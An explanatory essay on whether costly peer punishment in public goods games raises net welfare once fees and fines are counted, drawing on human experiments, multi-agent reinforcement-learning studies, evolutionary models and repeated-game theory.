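# Is Costly Punishment Efficient Once Its Cost Is Counted?

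## Social dilemmas, costly punishment and learning agents

In peer punishment, often called costly punishment, one member of a group gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another member's. Economists, psychologists and biologists study it as a way for people to sustain cooperation without courts or police, and AI researchers now include it in the simulations where they train groups of artificial agents. The punishment itself is always wasteful, because it lowers both members' payoffs. Suppose four people share a project. Three put in everything they have, while the fourth, a free rider, puts in nothing and takes an equal share of the proceeds. The three cannot expel the free rider or recover what the free rider kept. They can only spend some of their own earnings to destroy some of the free rider's, and hope that the free rider contributes next time. If that doesn't happen, the group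 ends up poorer than if the three had not punished at all.

Punishment is efficient, as the term is used here, if the group ends up with more when punishment is available than when it isn't, after subtracting both what punishers spend and what their targets lose. Punishment can greatly increase cooperation and still be inefficient.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In a social dilemma, individuals gain by acting selfishly, although all of them would do better if all cooperated. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the example of a public park. Each visitor saves effort by leaving rubbish behind after a picnic, but if everyone does so, the park is ruined.

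The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* presents it as an exchange of gifts. Each player can pay $1 to give the other $3. If both give (cooperate), each gains $2. If neither gives (both defect), neither gains. If only one gives, the giver loses $1 and the other gains $3. A player saves $1 by not giving, whatever the other does, so two players who each follow their own interest forgo $2 apiece.

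The public goods game extends this conflict to larger groups, and one set of numbers recurs across many experiments. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, at the same time, how many to contribute to a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes c tokens, in a group that contributes C tokens in total, therefore earns

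20 − c + 0.4 × C.

A contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. For players who contribute all or nothing, the possible earnings are these:

| Other players who contribute 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 20 if no one contributes. But a player always earns 12 more by keeping the tokens, however many others contribute. *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* used this all-or-nothing choice in its experiments. A contribution of 20 tokens becomes 32 for the group, of which 8 go back to the contributor.

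A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Full contribution is not an equilibrium here, because any one player could move from 32 tokens to 44 by keeping everything. The only equilibrium is the one where nobody contributes and each player ends with 20 tokens, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

### Adding a punishment stage

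In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage to this game. Players see what each of the others contributed and can then assign them punishment points. Each point cuts the target's first-stage earnings by 10 per cent, and the punisher pays from 1 token for one point up to 30 tokens for ten. If a lone free rider holds 44 tokens, each point destroys 4.4 of them, but the first point costs the punisher 1 token and the tenth costs a further 5.

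Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment used simpler prices, which several later experiments adopted. Each unit of punishment costs the punisher a fee of 1 token and the target a fine of 3 tokens, so the fine-to-fee ratio, k, is 3. The fine goes back to the experimenter and no player gains it, so each unit has a sanction cost (fee plus fine) of 4 tokens. *Internal vs. External* (2026), which includes a public goods game for AI agents, uses the same prices.

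In a single-round game, a player who cares only about their own tokens should never punish. Contributions are already made when the second stage begins, so punishing costs a token and earns nothing, because there is no later round in which the target could behave better. Players who foresee this expect no punishment and keep their tokens, as they would without a second stage. This reasoning, which starts with the last decision and works backward, is called backward induction. It leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply to the others' plans at every stage, so no one relies on a threat that would not be worth carrying out.

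The argument also applies to a ten-round game if all players know that the tenth round is the last. Nobody punishes or contributes in round ten, so nobody has a reason to in round nine, and so on back to the start. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, derive the same prediction for every fine from 1 to 4 tokens per token spent, because a heavier fine makes no difference if nobody will pay to impose it.

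Future rounds can give the group a reason to punish, but each member still faces a second dilemma because, as Sigmund puts it, providing incentives for collective action is itself a public good. Everyone benefits when a free rider reforms, but only the punisher pays the fee. Each contributor would therefore prefer to be a second-order free rider, who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others.

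People did punish, and contributions rose. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, average contributions were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, they were 7.5 and 17.0, and 82.5 per cent of participants contributed all their tokens in the final round with punishment. Participants mainly punished those who had given less than the rest of their group. They still punished in the last round, even in sessions where they knew they would never meet the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked a separate set of people to imagine meeting a free rider in a group whose other members contributed a lot, and the median annoyance was 6 on a seven-point scale.

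Pfattheicher and Keller found similar behaviour at a ratio of 3 with changing groups. About three quarters of their 182 participants, all men, punished at least once in six rounds. On average, each participant spent 7.3 tokens punishing people who had contributed less than he had. Since each token spent took three from the person punished, the fees and fines together came to about 29 tokens per participant, out of the 120 each received over the six rounds.

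### Cooperation rate, gross welfare and net welfare

Three measures describe how a group has done, and they can move in different directions. The cooperation rate is the share of cooperative choices, or the share of the endowment that players contribute. Gross welfare is the group's total payoff from the underlying game. Net welfare is that total minus fees and fines.

In the round with one free rider, the cooperation rate is 75 per cent and gross welfare is 116 tokens: 44 for the free rider and 24 for each contributor. Suppose the contributors together buy five units of punishment, the smallest whole number that makes free riding less profitable than contributing. The free rider is left with 29 tokens, instead of the 32 that contributing would have earned. The contributors pay 5 tokens in fees and the free rider loses 15, so net welfare falls to 96. The three contributions had raised the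 group's total by 36 tokens, from 80 with no contributions, and punishment destroyed 20 of them. That loss can't be recovered within the round, and punishment can offset it only through contributions that would not otherwise happen, because players fear it beforehand or change their behaviour afterwards.

Christoph Hauert's *Public Goods with punishment* reports a small classroom game in which punishment raised cooperation but lowered net earnings. The 25 players, in groups of five, received 20 points each and played a single round. Every point contributed gave half a point to each member of the group, and a player had to give up half a point to remove one from someone else. Average contributions were 4.0 points without punishment and 9.6 with it, so the cooperation rate rose from 20 to 48 per cent. Average earnings before sanction costs also rose, from 26.1 points to 34.4. After sanction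 costs they were 18.6, less than the 20 points each player would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished. The game is a weak guide to what punishment usually does, because it was small and had no later rounds in which punished free riders could contribute more and offset the sanction costs, but it shows that the cooperation rate can be a misleading measure of whether punishment leaves players better off.

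Repetition matters because punishment should become rarer as cooperation spreads. Sigmund notes that average income in the punishment rounds of Fehr and Gächter's experiment was usually lower than without punishment, but expects that a stable group will eventually need punishment only as a threat.

Net welfare is a sum, so a token taken from a free rider counts the same as a token taken from a contributor. A group that cares about this difference needs a separate measure of how equally earnings are distributed.

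### Agents that learn by reinforcement

The players in a computer simulation need not reason about equilibria at all. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour so that the numbers grow. The number is the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives, for each thing it might observe, the probability of each action it might take. Training changes the policy to increase the expected discounted return, the sum

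r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Discounting bears directly on punishment. If a punished free rider contributes 20 tokens in some later round, the punisher's share is 8. With γ at 0.9, those 8 tokens count as 7.2 if they arrive one step later and as 2.8 if they arrive after ten steps. The fee counts in full at once.

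In the experiments that most resemble human groups, several agents learn independently and at the same time. Each has its own policy, sees only part of the world and learns from its own reward. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it are also learning. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, study punishment among such agents in a simulated world where they gather berries, some of which are taboo. The agents see only pixels, so they must learn to recognise objects, move and aim a punishing beam before they can punish anyone. They learn to obey a taboo only once others punish violations reliably. Agents that have not yet mastered the beam also hit others who broke no rule, so misdirected punishment arises from the learning itself, without the researchers adding any errors.

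In a world like this, no single action counts as cooperating. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore define a social dilemma in terms of whole policies, which they sort into cooperating and defecting ones. An agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it cooperates alone. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (defecting brings more reward when most others cooperate), fear (it brings more when most others defect) or both. The four-player token game meets every condition. Each player gets 32 if all cooperate, 20 if all defect and 8 for cooperating alone. A player who defects alone gets 44, so the game has both greed (44 exceeds 32) and fear (20 exceeds 8).

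In Harvest, one of their own environments, five agents pick apples from a field where apples regrow faster if more remain nearby. If all five pick as fast as they can, they strip the field bare. Agents can fine one another with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 apple's worth and the target's by 50.

### Training reward and evaluation score

A participant in a laboratory experiment leaves with one sum of money. For learning agents, the researcher chooses two separate numbers, the training reward that each agent learns to maximise and the evaluation score reported to judge the group. The researcher can include fees and fines in either number, both or neither.

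Agents can also be trained on a reward other than their own payoff. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, train teams of up to nine language-model agents on a single collective reward. If such agents could punish, the fee would lower the shared reward by the same amount whichever agent paid it, so no agent would have a private reason to leave the punishing to others. Hughes and colleagues choose not to train on group reward because they want to study how self-interested individuals come to cooperate, and group reward assumes that problem away.

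In the Harvest experiments by Hughes and colleagues, fees and fines reduce both the rewards from which the agents learn and the collective return, which is the total that all the agents received. A separate plot shows how many apples were eaten, without subtracting fees and fines. Comparing this plot with the collective return, they found that agents trained to dislike earning less than others preserved the apples but lost "huge amounts" to fines. The training reward also included a penalty for inequality that was not counted in the collective return.

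Other studies include the costs of punishment in training but leave them out of the reported score. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent's training reward is its reward from the environment minus the fees it pays and the fines it receives. The learning curves for the four grid-world games show only the environment reward. In one of these, the Coin Game, a coin is worth 1 point and a punishment at full strength destroys 2.2 points, none of which appears in the curve. Punishment became infrequent once agents trained together had learned to avoid it, so the missing amount may be small by the end of training, though it could be considerable earlier. One of the comparison methods trains its agents to maximise the collective environment reward, which leaves the costs out of both the training reward and the score.

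Some designs have no fee for punishing. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), agents on a grid play a public goods game in which defectors lose reward according to how many of their neighbours cooperate, and no agent pays to impose the loss. Such a design can test how fines affect defectors, but not whether anyone would pay to impose them.

Köster and colleagues keep the fee for punishing but give the punisher more than the fee back when the target has broken a taboo. When the beam hits, the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the punisher receives those 35 points, so its training reward rises by 15 while the group's total falls by 20.

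## When the gain in cooperation covers the cost of punishing

Two sums decide whether punishment is efficient. One is the extra gross welfare a group earns because its members can punish, added up over every round in which the extra cooperation lasts. The other is the sanction cost of all the punishments they carry out. Let Gₜ be gross welfare in round t, Bₜ what it would have been in that round without punishment, and nₜ the number of punishments. Punishment is efficient when

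Σ (Gₜ − Bₜ) > Σ nₜ × (f + F).

Since the fine F is k times the fee f, each punishment costs the group f × (1 + k).

In the four-player token game, each contributed token raises the group's total by 0.6. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, each unit of punishment lowers that total by 4, so the group breaks even only if the punishment leads to about 6.7 extra contributed tokens, immediately or in later rounds.

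### One free rider

Suppose again that three players contribute fully and the fourth gains 12 tokens by keeping everything. A fine of 12 cancels this gain, while the fine of 15 in the earlier example made contributing strictly better. At k = 3, the contributors pay 4 tokens to impose a fine of 12, so the group loses 16 in total.

If the free rider now contributes 20 tokens in every round, the other three each earn 8 more than before and the former free rider earns 12 less, so the group gains 12 tokens a round. After one round the group is still 4 tokens short of recovering its loss from the punishment, and it recovers the rest in the second. At k = 1 the same fine costs 12 tokens to impose and the group loses 24, so it only breaks even at the end of the second round. The table shows the group's running total, compared with leaving the free rider alone. The last column shows the total if the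 free rider never reforms and the others repeat the fine every round.

| | k = 3, free rider reforms | k = 1, free rider reforms | k = 3, free rider never reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round of the first fine | −16 | −24 | −16 |
| One round later | −4 | −12 | −32 |
| Two rounds later | +8 | 0 | −48 |
| Three rounds later | +20 | +12 | −64 |

In this game the group needs 1 + 1/k rounds of reformed behaviour to recover the cost of one deterring fine. A higher k reduces that number, but never below one, because even if punishing were free, the fine itself would destroy 12 tokens, and one round of contributions from the former free rider is worth exactly 12 tokens.

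Punishment can cost more than it gains when a free rider is slow to start contributing. In a ten-round game, fining a free rider four times before they start contributing costs the group 64 tokens, and their later contributions add 72, for a net gain of 8. If it takes five fines, the group spends 80 tokens and gains 60, for a net loss of 20.

The third column holds only if the other players would have contributed anyway. Three contributions add 36 tokens to the group's total, so if the other three would have stopped contributing without punishment, spending 16 tokens a round to punish a free rider who will never contribute leaves the group 20 ahead. The baseline Bₜ therefore matters as much as any effect on the target. Nobody can observe it directly, so an experimenter has to estimate it from similar groups that cannot punish.

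Misdirected punishment of contributors adds to the total cost just as other punishment does. It also reduces the gain from cooperation if the punished contributors then give less.

A punisher's break-even point differs from the group's. If one contributor pays the whole fee of 4 at k = 3, they get back 8 tokens in each round that the former free rider contributes. If the reform lasts only one round, the punisher gains 4 tokens overall but the group loses 4, because the punisher's payoff doesn't include the target's loss. At k = 1, the punisher pays 12 and needs two rounds to profit. So a self-interested player may punish when it hurts the group, or refuse to when it would help.

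### Fines that someone receives

This assumes that nobody receives the fine. If it goes to another member of the group, the group loses only the fee. At k = 3, the deterring fine then costs the group 4 tokens instead of 16, and a single round of contributions more than covers it.

Economists who study law have long favoured monetary fines for this reason. David Friedman, in *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, compares punishments by the ratio of their total cost to the deterrence they produce. When an offender pays a $1,000 fine, the legal system gains what the offender loses, so the total cost is zero. Prison imposes losses on both the prisoner and the people who pay for it. Friedman's first explanation for why courts don't fine every offender is that some can't pay a fine large enough to deter them.

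Treating fines as costless also removes any reason to keep them small. In *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control*, Carr-Hill and Stern show that Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime has no finite best punishment in that case. They suggest that explaining the penalties people actually impose requires some notion of retribution.

A transfer also changes who wants to punish, and whom. If the punisher keeps the fine, then at k = 3 each token spent on punishing brings in 3, so everyone has a reason to punish and the second-order free rider disappears. But fining a contributor is just as profitable as fining a free rider. If each of the four players buys one unit against each of the others, everyone pays 3 tokens in fees, loses 9 in fines and collects 9, ending 3 tokens poorer. Since contributors and free riders lose the same amount, the fines no longer deter free riding.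 The taboo environment of Köster and colleagues avoids this by paying the punisher only when the target has broken the rule, which requires the environment to include a reliable way of detecting violations.

Another option is to give the fine to members other than the punisher. Page, Putterman and Garcia (2008), in *Getting Punishment Right*, tested this with students at Brown University who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round, and the public good paid each member the usual 0.4 per dollar contributed. Reducing someone's earnings by a dollar cost the punisher 0.25, so k was 4. In 16 groups, nobody received the fines. In another 16, the punisher had to give every dollar taken to one or both of the other two members.

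| Average per player per round | Fines destroyed | Fines passed to other members |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, out of 10 | 7.09 | 9.03 |
| Earnings | 12.88 | 15.18 |
| Earnings without counting the transfers received | 12.88 | 14.20 |

Some of the higher earnings in the last row come simply from not destroying money. When Page and colleagues recalculated earnings as if the transferred fines had also been destroyed, $1.32 of the $2.30 difference remained. They attribute this remainder to better incentives, since high contributors now received money that free riders lost. These rewards also offset much of the misdirected punishment. A high contributor fined by one member and rewarded by two others saw only the net change and might never learn of the fine.

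The adjusted difference falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, even in a one-tailed test. The researchers ran the sessions with destroyed fines in 2000 and 2001 and those with transferred fines in 2006, so the two sets of students may have differed in other ways. Since every group could punish, the experiment can show that transferring fines is better than destroying them, but not that either is better than having no punishment.

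Participants did not punish more when the fines stayed in the group, even though punishing then cost the group much less. They imposed larger fines in two other versions of the experiment, where players who had paid a dollar to see what others contributed could punish at no further charge. Participants responded to what punishing cost them personally, but the experiment did not detect a response to what it cost the group.

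Page and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Casari and Plott in which punishers did keep the fine, so they had a selfish reason to punish.

### Rewarding contributors instead

A group can also encourage contributions by paying those who contribute. If the recipient gains exactly what the giver spends, the group loses nothing. In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker compared such rewards with punishment at k = 1. Groups of four played ten ordinary rounds of a public goods game, then ten in which each player received six extra tokens after seeing the contributions. Players could keep these tokens, worth 10 cents each, or spend them. In some groups each token spent took 10 cents from another player, and in others it gave another player 10 cents. In a third set of groups, players could do either.

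Contributing a token in this game cost its owner 10 cents and produced 20 cents for the group, a net gain of 10 cents. A punishment token destroyed 20 cents, so it had to lead to two extra contributed tokens to recover its cost. Sefton and colleagues estimate that one punishment token raised the target's next contribution by about a tenth of a token, worth 1 cent to the group. Even if that increase had lasted nine more rounds, it would have recovered less than half the cost. At these prices, punishment could recover its cost only by leading people to contribute to avoid it, and an estimate of how targets respond does not measure that effect.

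A reward token raised the recipient's next contribution by about one token and cost the group nothing. But players spent 41 per cent of their extra tokens on rewards in the first of these rounds and only 3 per cent in the last. By then, contributions had fallen below those of groups with no second stage. Spending on punishment fell less, from 31 to 16 per cent, and contributions stayed above half of the endowment.

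Sefton and colleagues note that nobody has to carry out a threat of punishment if it works, whereas someone has to pay for a reward each time it works, so the total cost of rewards grows as cooperation spreads. Groups that could both punish and reward contributed and earned the most.

### Cooperation and welfare among imitators

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members copy successful strategies instead of reasoning about them. Most work on punishment in this field measures how much cooperation it produces. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) also computes net welfare, and finds that what increases cooperation often does not increase welfare.

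Their model has a population of 50 players who all meet one another in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In the version with punishment there is a third strategy, the punisher, who cooperates and then pays a fee of 1 to fine any defector. With the fee at 1, the fine equals k. The payoffs to the player in each row are these:

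| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | 2 − k |
| Punisher | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The version with rewards replaces the punisher with a rewarder, who cooperates and then pays 1 to give k to anyone else who cooperated:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 + k |
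| Defector | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rewarder | 0 | −1 | k |

At each step one randomly chosen player may change strategy. With a probability of 1 per cent, the mutation rate, the player switches to another strategy at random. Otherwise the player looks at one other member of the population and copies that member's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β × (own payoff − other's payoff))).

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 50 per cent, whatever the two players earn. If the other player earns 1 more, the probability is 52 per cent at β = 0.1 and 73 per cent at β = 1. Han and colleagues use these rules to calculate how often the population is in each of its 1,326 possible compositions in the long run, and from that the average cooperation rate and payoff.

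Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when selection was weak and k was high, but reward usually produced higher welfare. As k increased, welfare generally rose under reward and usually fell under punishment, even where punishment was increasing cooperation. These patterns held when the mutation rate and the game's payoffs were changed, and more mutation made punishment look worse. When selection was strong (β = 1), neither incentive produced much cooperation at any k up to 5.

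The payoffs explain much of this. In this game, each act of cooperation takes 1 from the cooperator and gives 2 to the recipient, so gross welfare per player equals the cooperation rate, and any difference between net welfare and that rate must come from the incentives. When selection is very weak, the population is divided roughly equally among the three strategies. Two thirds of players then cooperate, and gross welfare is 0.67 per player. A player is a punisher facing a defector in one of every nine cases, and each time the pair loses 1 + k. Net welfare is therefore 0.67 − (1 + k)/9, or 0.44 at k = 1, 0.22 at k = 3 and zero at k = 5. It falls because, when selection is this weak, a larger fine increases the loss from each punishment but barely changes how many players defect.

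Stronger selection lets larger fines drive out more defectors, but mutation keeps producing new ones, and every punisher fines each of them the full amount.

In the token game, by contrast, a higher k reduced the cost of punishing from 24 tokens to 16. Players there choose a fine just large enough to deter, and a higher k lets them impose it for a smaller fee. Han and colleagues fix the fee at 1, so a higher k means a larger fine, whether or not the population needs it. Where almost everyone is a punisher, any fine above 1 already makes defection unprofitable, and a fine of 5 destroys much more than is needed to deter it.

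Some of the high welfare under reward comes from the rewards themselves. When k exceeds 1, a reward gives the recipient more than it costs the giver, so it creates wealth even if it changes nobody's behaviour. In the equally divided population, welfare with rewards at k = 3 is 1.11 per player, more than the 1 per player that universal cooperation would produce without incentives, even though a third of the players defect. Some real favours are worth more to the recipient than to the giver, but a payment of money is not. A comparison at k = 1 is fairer because a reward is then a pure transfer. The equally divided population earns 0.67 per player with rewards and 0.44 with punishment at that value, so welfare is still higher under reward, by exactly the amount that punishment destroys.

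### Punishment by a central institution

Groups often leave punishing to an authority, which removes the second-order free rider because no individual has to volunteer. Earlier theoretical work mostly tried to minimise what such an authority spends. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for example, derives the reward and punishment schemes that reach a cooperation target at the lowest cumulative cost to the authority. That cost corresponds to the fee and leaves out what the punished lose. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) maximises welfare instead, though only for rewards, and finds that the best incentive per person differs substantially from those that minimise cost or maximise cooperation.

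Han and colleagues also modelled an institution that could fine or reward players, in a population of only cooperators and defectors, with β at 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent. Fines and rewards of the same size have the same effect on cooperation, because imitation depends only on the difference between the two strategies' payoffs, but their effects on welfare differ greatly. Welfare here is the population's payoff minus the institution's spending, and in this game it is positive when the population does better than one in which everyone defects. Punishment achieved positive welfare only when k, the fine a defector pays per unit the institution spends, was above 2. Rewards could achieve it even when the recipient got only 0.7 for each unit spent.

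At k = 3, welfare was highest with a fine of about 1.6, when about 80 per cent of players cooperated. A larger fine would have brought cooperation closer to 100 per cent but lowered welfare. At a fine of 1.6, each defector loses 1.6 and the institution spends another 0.53 to impose it. With a fifth of the population defecting, that comes to about 0.43 per player, more than half of the 0.8 that cooperation produces. Raising the fine makes some of the remaining defectors cooperate, but it increases the loss from punishing each of the others, including those that mutation keeps adding. With the inefficient reward, welfare peaked when only about half the population cooperated.

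In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extend these simulations with a proof that the fine that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the fine that exactly cancels a defector's advantage. In the second case, it gets closer to that fine as selection strengthens. In their numerical work, the best fine was usually zero. To find a case where some punishment was worthwhile, they used a game in which cooperating cost 0.2 and gave the other player 5, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 25, compared with 2 in the game of Han, Duong and Perc.

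Another of their theorems gives the efficiency above which reward beats a fine of the same size, whatever that size is. Suppose each unit the institution spends adds a units to a cooperator's payoff or takes k units from a defector's. Raising a cooperator's payoff by 1 then costs the institution 1/a, but the cooperator gains 1, so society loses 1/a − 1. Lowering a defector's payoff by 1 costs the institution 1/k, and the defector also loses 1, so society loses 1/k + 1. With 100 players and k = 0.6, the threshold for a is about 0.31. The threshold rises with k but never reaches 0.55, so a reward scheme that wastes 45 per cent of its budget would still beat punishment that cost the institution nothing to administer.

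That result depends on how Nguyen and colleagues measure welfare. Their model starts with a single mutant in a uniform population and adds up welfare only until one strategy has taken over. The total therefore leaves out what happens once everyone cooperates, when an institution that punishes defectors has nobody to punish, while one that rewards cooperators must pay the whole population.

The total is also higher when transitions are slow. When selection is strong and reward is a pure transfer, the formulas for 100 players give a total about 1.7 times higher if the incentive makes the two strategies equally profitable than if it is slightly larger. The larger incentive brings the population to full cooperation sooner, so there are fewer mixed states to add up. The best incentive may lie near the point of equal profit partly because populations take longer to change there.

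Rewards also need funding. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, model a government that must pay for its bonuses through an income tax. In their main example each person plays four prisoner's dilemmas per period, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one exploits the other. The government recognises a person's behaviour correctly with probability p, so it gives some bonuses to defectors. The smallest bonus that makes cooperation worthwhile is then

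4 × (1 + x) / (2p − 1),

where x is the share of people who cooperate. The bonus has to rise as cooperation spreads, because defectors gain more when there are more cooperators to exploit. With perfect recognition and full cooperation it is 8, on top of earnings of 12, and paying for it takes a tax of 40 per cent. If the government is right only 75 per cent of the time, the bonus must be 16. The taxes and bonuses are transfers, but the cost of identifying cooperators is not. Once Vaccario and colleagues include administrative costs, perfect cooperation becomes impossible, although a government that adjusts its accuracy to the level of cooperation can still get close. Punishing institutions face the same problem of recognition, and their mistakes fall on cooperators as fines.

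Real groups usually have peer punishment, peer reward and an authority together. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) model all three in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*. Their 10,000 simulated players sit on a grid, play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and copy neighbours who do better. Each player is a plain cooperator, a defector, a punisher or a rewarder, and an institution can pay or fine any of these types. Punishers again increased cooperation most, while rewarders increased welfare most.

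Cooperation depended more on how the institution treated punishers than on how it treated ordinary cooperators. Paying ordinary cooperators left cooperation at about the same level as having no institution. Cooperation rose most when the institution paid punishers, or both punishers and rewarders. Fining punishers, as a state might fine vigilantes, almost eliminated cooperation. Only fines on defectors increased it.

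None of these policies removed the defectors, so the cost of punishing them never ended. Punishment compares worst with reward when this happens. With a peer fee of 0.6 and a peer fine of 1 or less, cooperation died out whatever the institution did. With a peer fine of 3, fining defectors preserved more cooperation than any other punishment policy, but cooperation still fell to less than a third of its initial level.

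### Fixed strategies and unused threats

In all these models of punishment, players follow a fixed strategy until they copy another one. Defectors defect even against punishers, and nobody cooperates for fear of being fined. Players also treat each meeting as the only one, so they don't take a fine as a warning about later meetings. Fines can spread cooperation only by lowering defectors' payoffs, which makes other players less likely to copy defectors and defectors more likely to copy someone else.

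This makes punishment costly. In the model of Han and colleagues, a lone defector among 49 punishers is fined by all of them. At k = 3 these fines destroy 196 units of payoff, and the loss recurs for as long as the defector remains. In the token game, a single fine of 12 changed a free rider's behaviour for many rounds. When people remember or anticipate fines, cooperation can continue with almost no punishment, and repeated games allow for such threats. A model without memory or foresight understates the gain on the left of the break-even condition and overstates the number of punishments on the right.

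Even without these assumptions, cooperation and welfare can diverge once the sanction cost is subtracted. They do so in the one-round classroom game that Hauert describes as well as in the simulations. The ranking of reward above punishment is less certain because it depends on how often people have to carry out a threat. At k = 1 in the model of Han and colleagues, reward leads only by the amount that punishment destroys, and that lead shrinks towards zero as punishments become rare.

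Other simplifications favor punishment. Han and colleagues leave out players who punish cooperators, mistakes by punishers, and retaliation against them, each of which would add punishments without adding cooperation.

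## Punishment as a threat that is rarely carried out

People who expect a fine can avoid it by cooperating. If the threat of punishment deters everyone, nobody has to carry it out, and the group gets the extra cooperation without incurring fees or fines. Suppose each of the four players in the token game expects to lose 15 tokens for keeping their endowment. Keeping it would gain them only 12, so they all contribute. The group earns 128 tokens a round, compared with 80 if nobody contributes, and the cost side of the break-even condition is zero, however destructive each punishment would have been.

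The strongest argument that costly punishment can be efficient is that the threat rarely has to be carried out. This assumes that players can see who has kept their tokens, that the fine is larger than the gain from keeping them, that someone would pay the fee to impose the fine, and that everyone knows all of this before choosing. If a player learns about the threat only by testing it, the group has already paid for a punishment.

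When all four hold, a larger fine costs the group nothing extra. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, shows the same for prison. If the authorities know all they need to, all sentences long enough to deter are equally good, because nobody serves them. In the imitation model of Han and colleagues, larger fines usually lowered welfare because some players kept defecting and paying them.

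### Why anyone would pay to punish

In a single round, "contribute, and fine anyone who doesn't" is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone kept their tokens would lose more in fines than they gained. But it isn't subgame perfect, because nobody gains by paying the fee to fine that player, so the threat isn't credible.

A future can make the threat credible. Suppose the game has no known last round, and players value a token in the next round at γ tokens now. The group names one contributor who must fine any free rider 15 tokens, for a fee of 5. If that contributor fails to do it, everyone stops contributing for good, and each player earns 20 tokens a round instead of 32. Paying the fee f is worthwhile when

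f < b × γ / (1 − γ),

where b is what continued cooperation earns the punisher each round, and γ / (1 − γ) is the present value of one token in every later round. With f at 5 and b at 12, γ has to be above 0.29.

The players could also deter free riding without fines, by threatening to stop contributing as soon as anyone keeps their tokens. A free rider would then gain 12 tokens once and lose 12 in every later round, which deters only players whose γ is at least 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Fines can therefore sustain cooperation among players who are too impatient to cooperate otherwise. Fines also waste less if somebody free rides, because one fine costs the group 20 tokens, while ending contributions costs it 48 in every later round.

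The condition above assumes that all future cooperation depends on one person's decision to pay. More generally, let q be the amount by which paying raises the probability that cooperation continues. The condition becomes

f < q × b × γ / (1 − γ).

The punisher should pay 5 tokens if doing so raises that probability by at least about 5 percentage points at γ = 0.9, or 42 points at γ = 0.5. If someone else would punish anyway, q is zero and paying isn't worthwhile, however patient the punisher is. Second-order free riders reason this way, which is why the example had to name a particular punisher and attach a penalty to refusing.

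Someone has to carry out that penalty too, which raises the same question. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an endless sequence of threats, in which players carry out each punishment only because they fear the next one. Depending on how players arrange the sequence, each punishment may have to be harsher than the one before, which may be impossible when players discount the future.

In the token game, the punishments need not become harsher. Suppose a player who refuses to pay the fee of 5 is fined 15 in the next round, and anyone who refuses to impose that fine is also fined 15 in the round after. Everyone along the chain has the same choice between paying 5 tokens now and losing 15 a round later, and pays if γ is above one third.

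Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved a general result of this kind. When players don't randomise, any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained by a simple set of rules, called a simple strategy profile. The rules specify what players do normally and one punishment for each player, so four players need only five plans. A player's punishment is the same whether they kept their tokens or refused to fine someone who did. A player already being punished may see little reason to behave in the meantime, but the others can deter further misbehaviour by restarting the punishment from the beginning.

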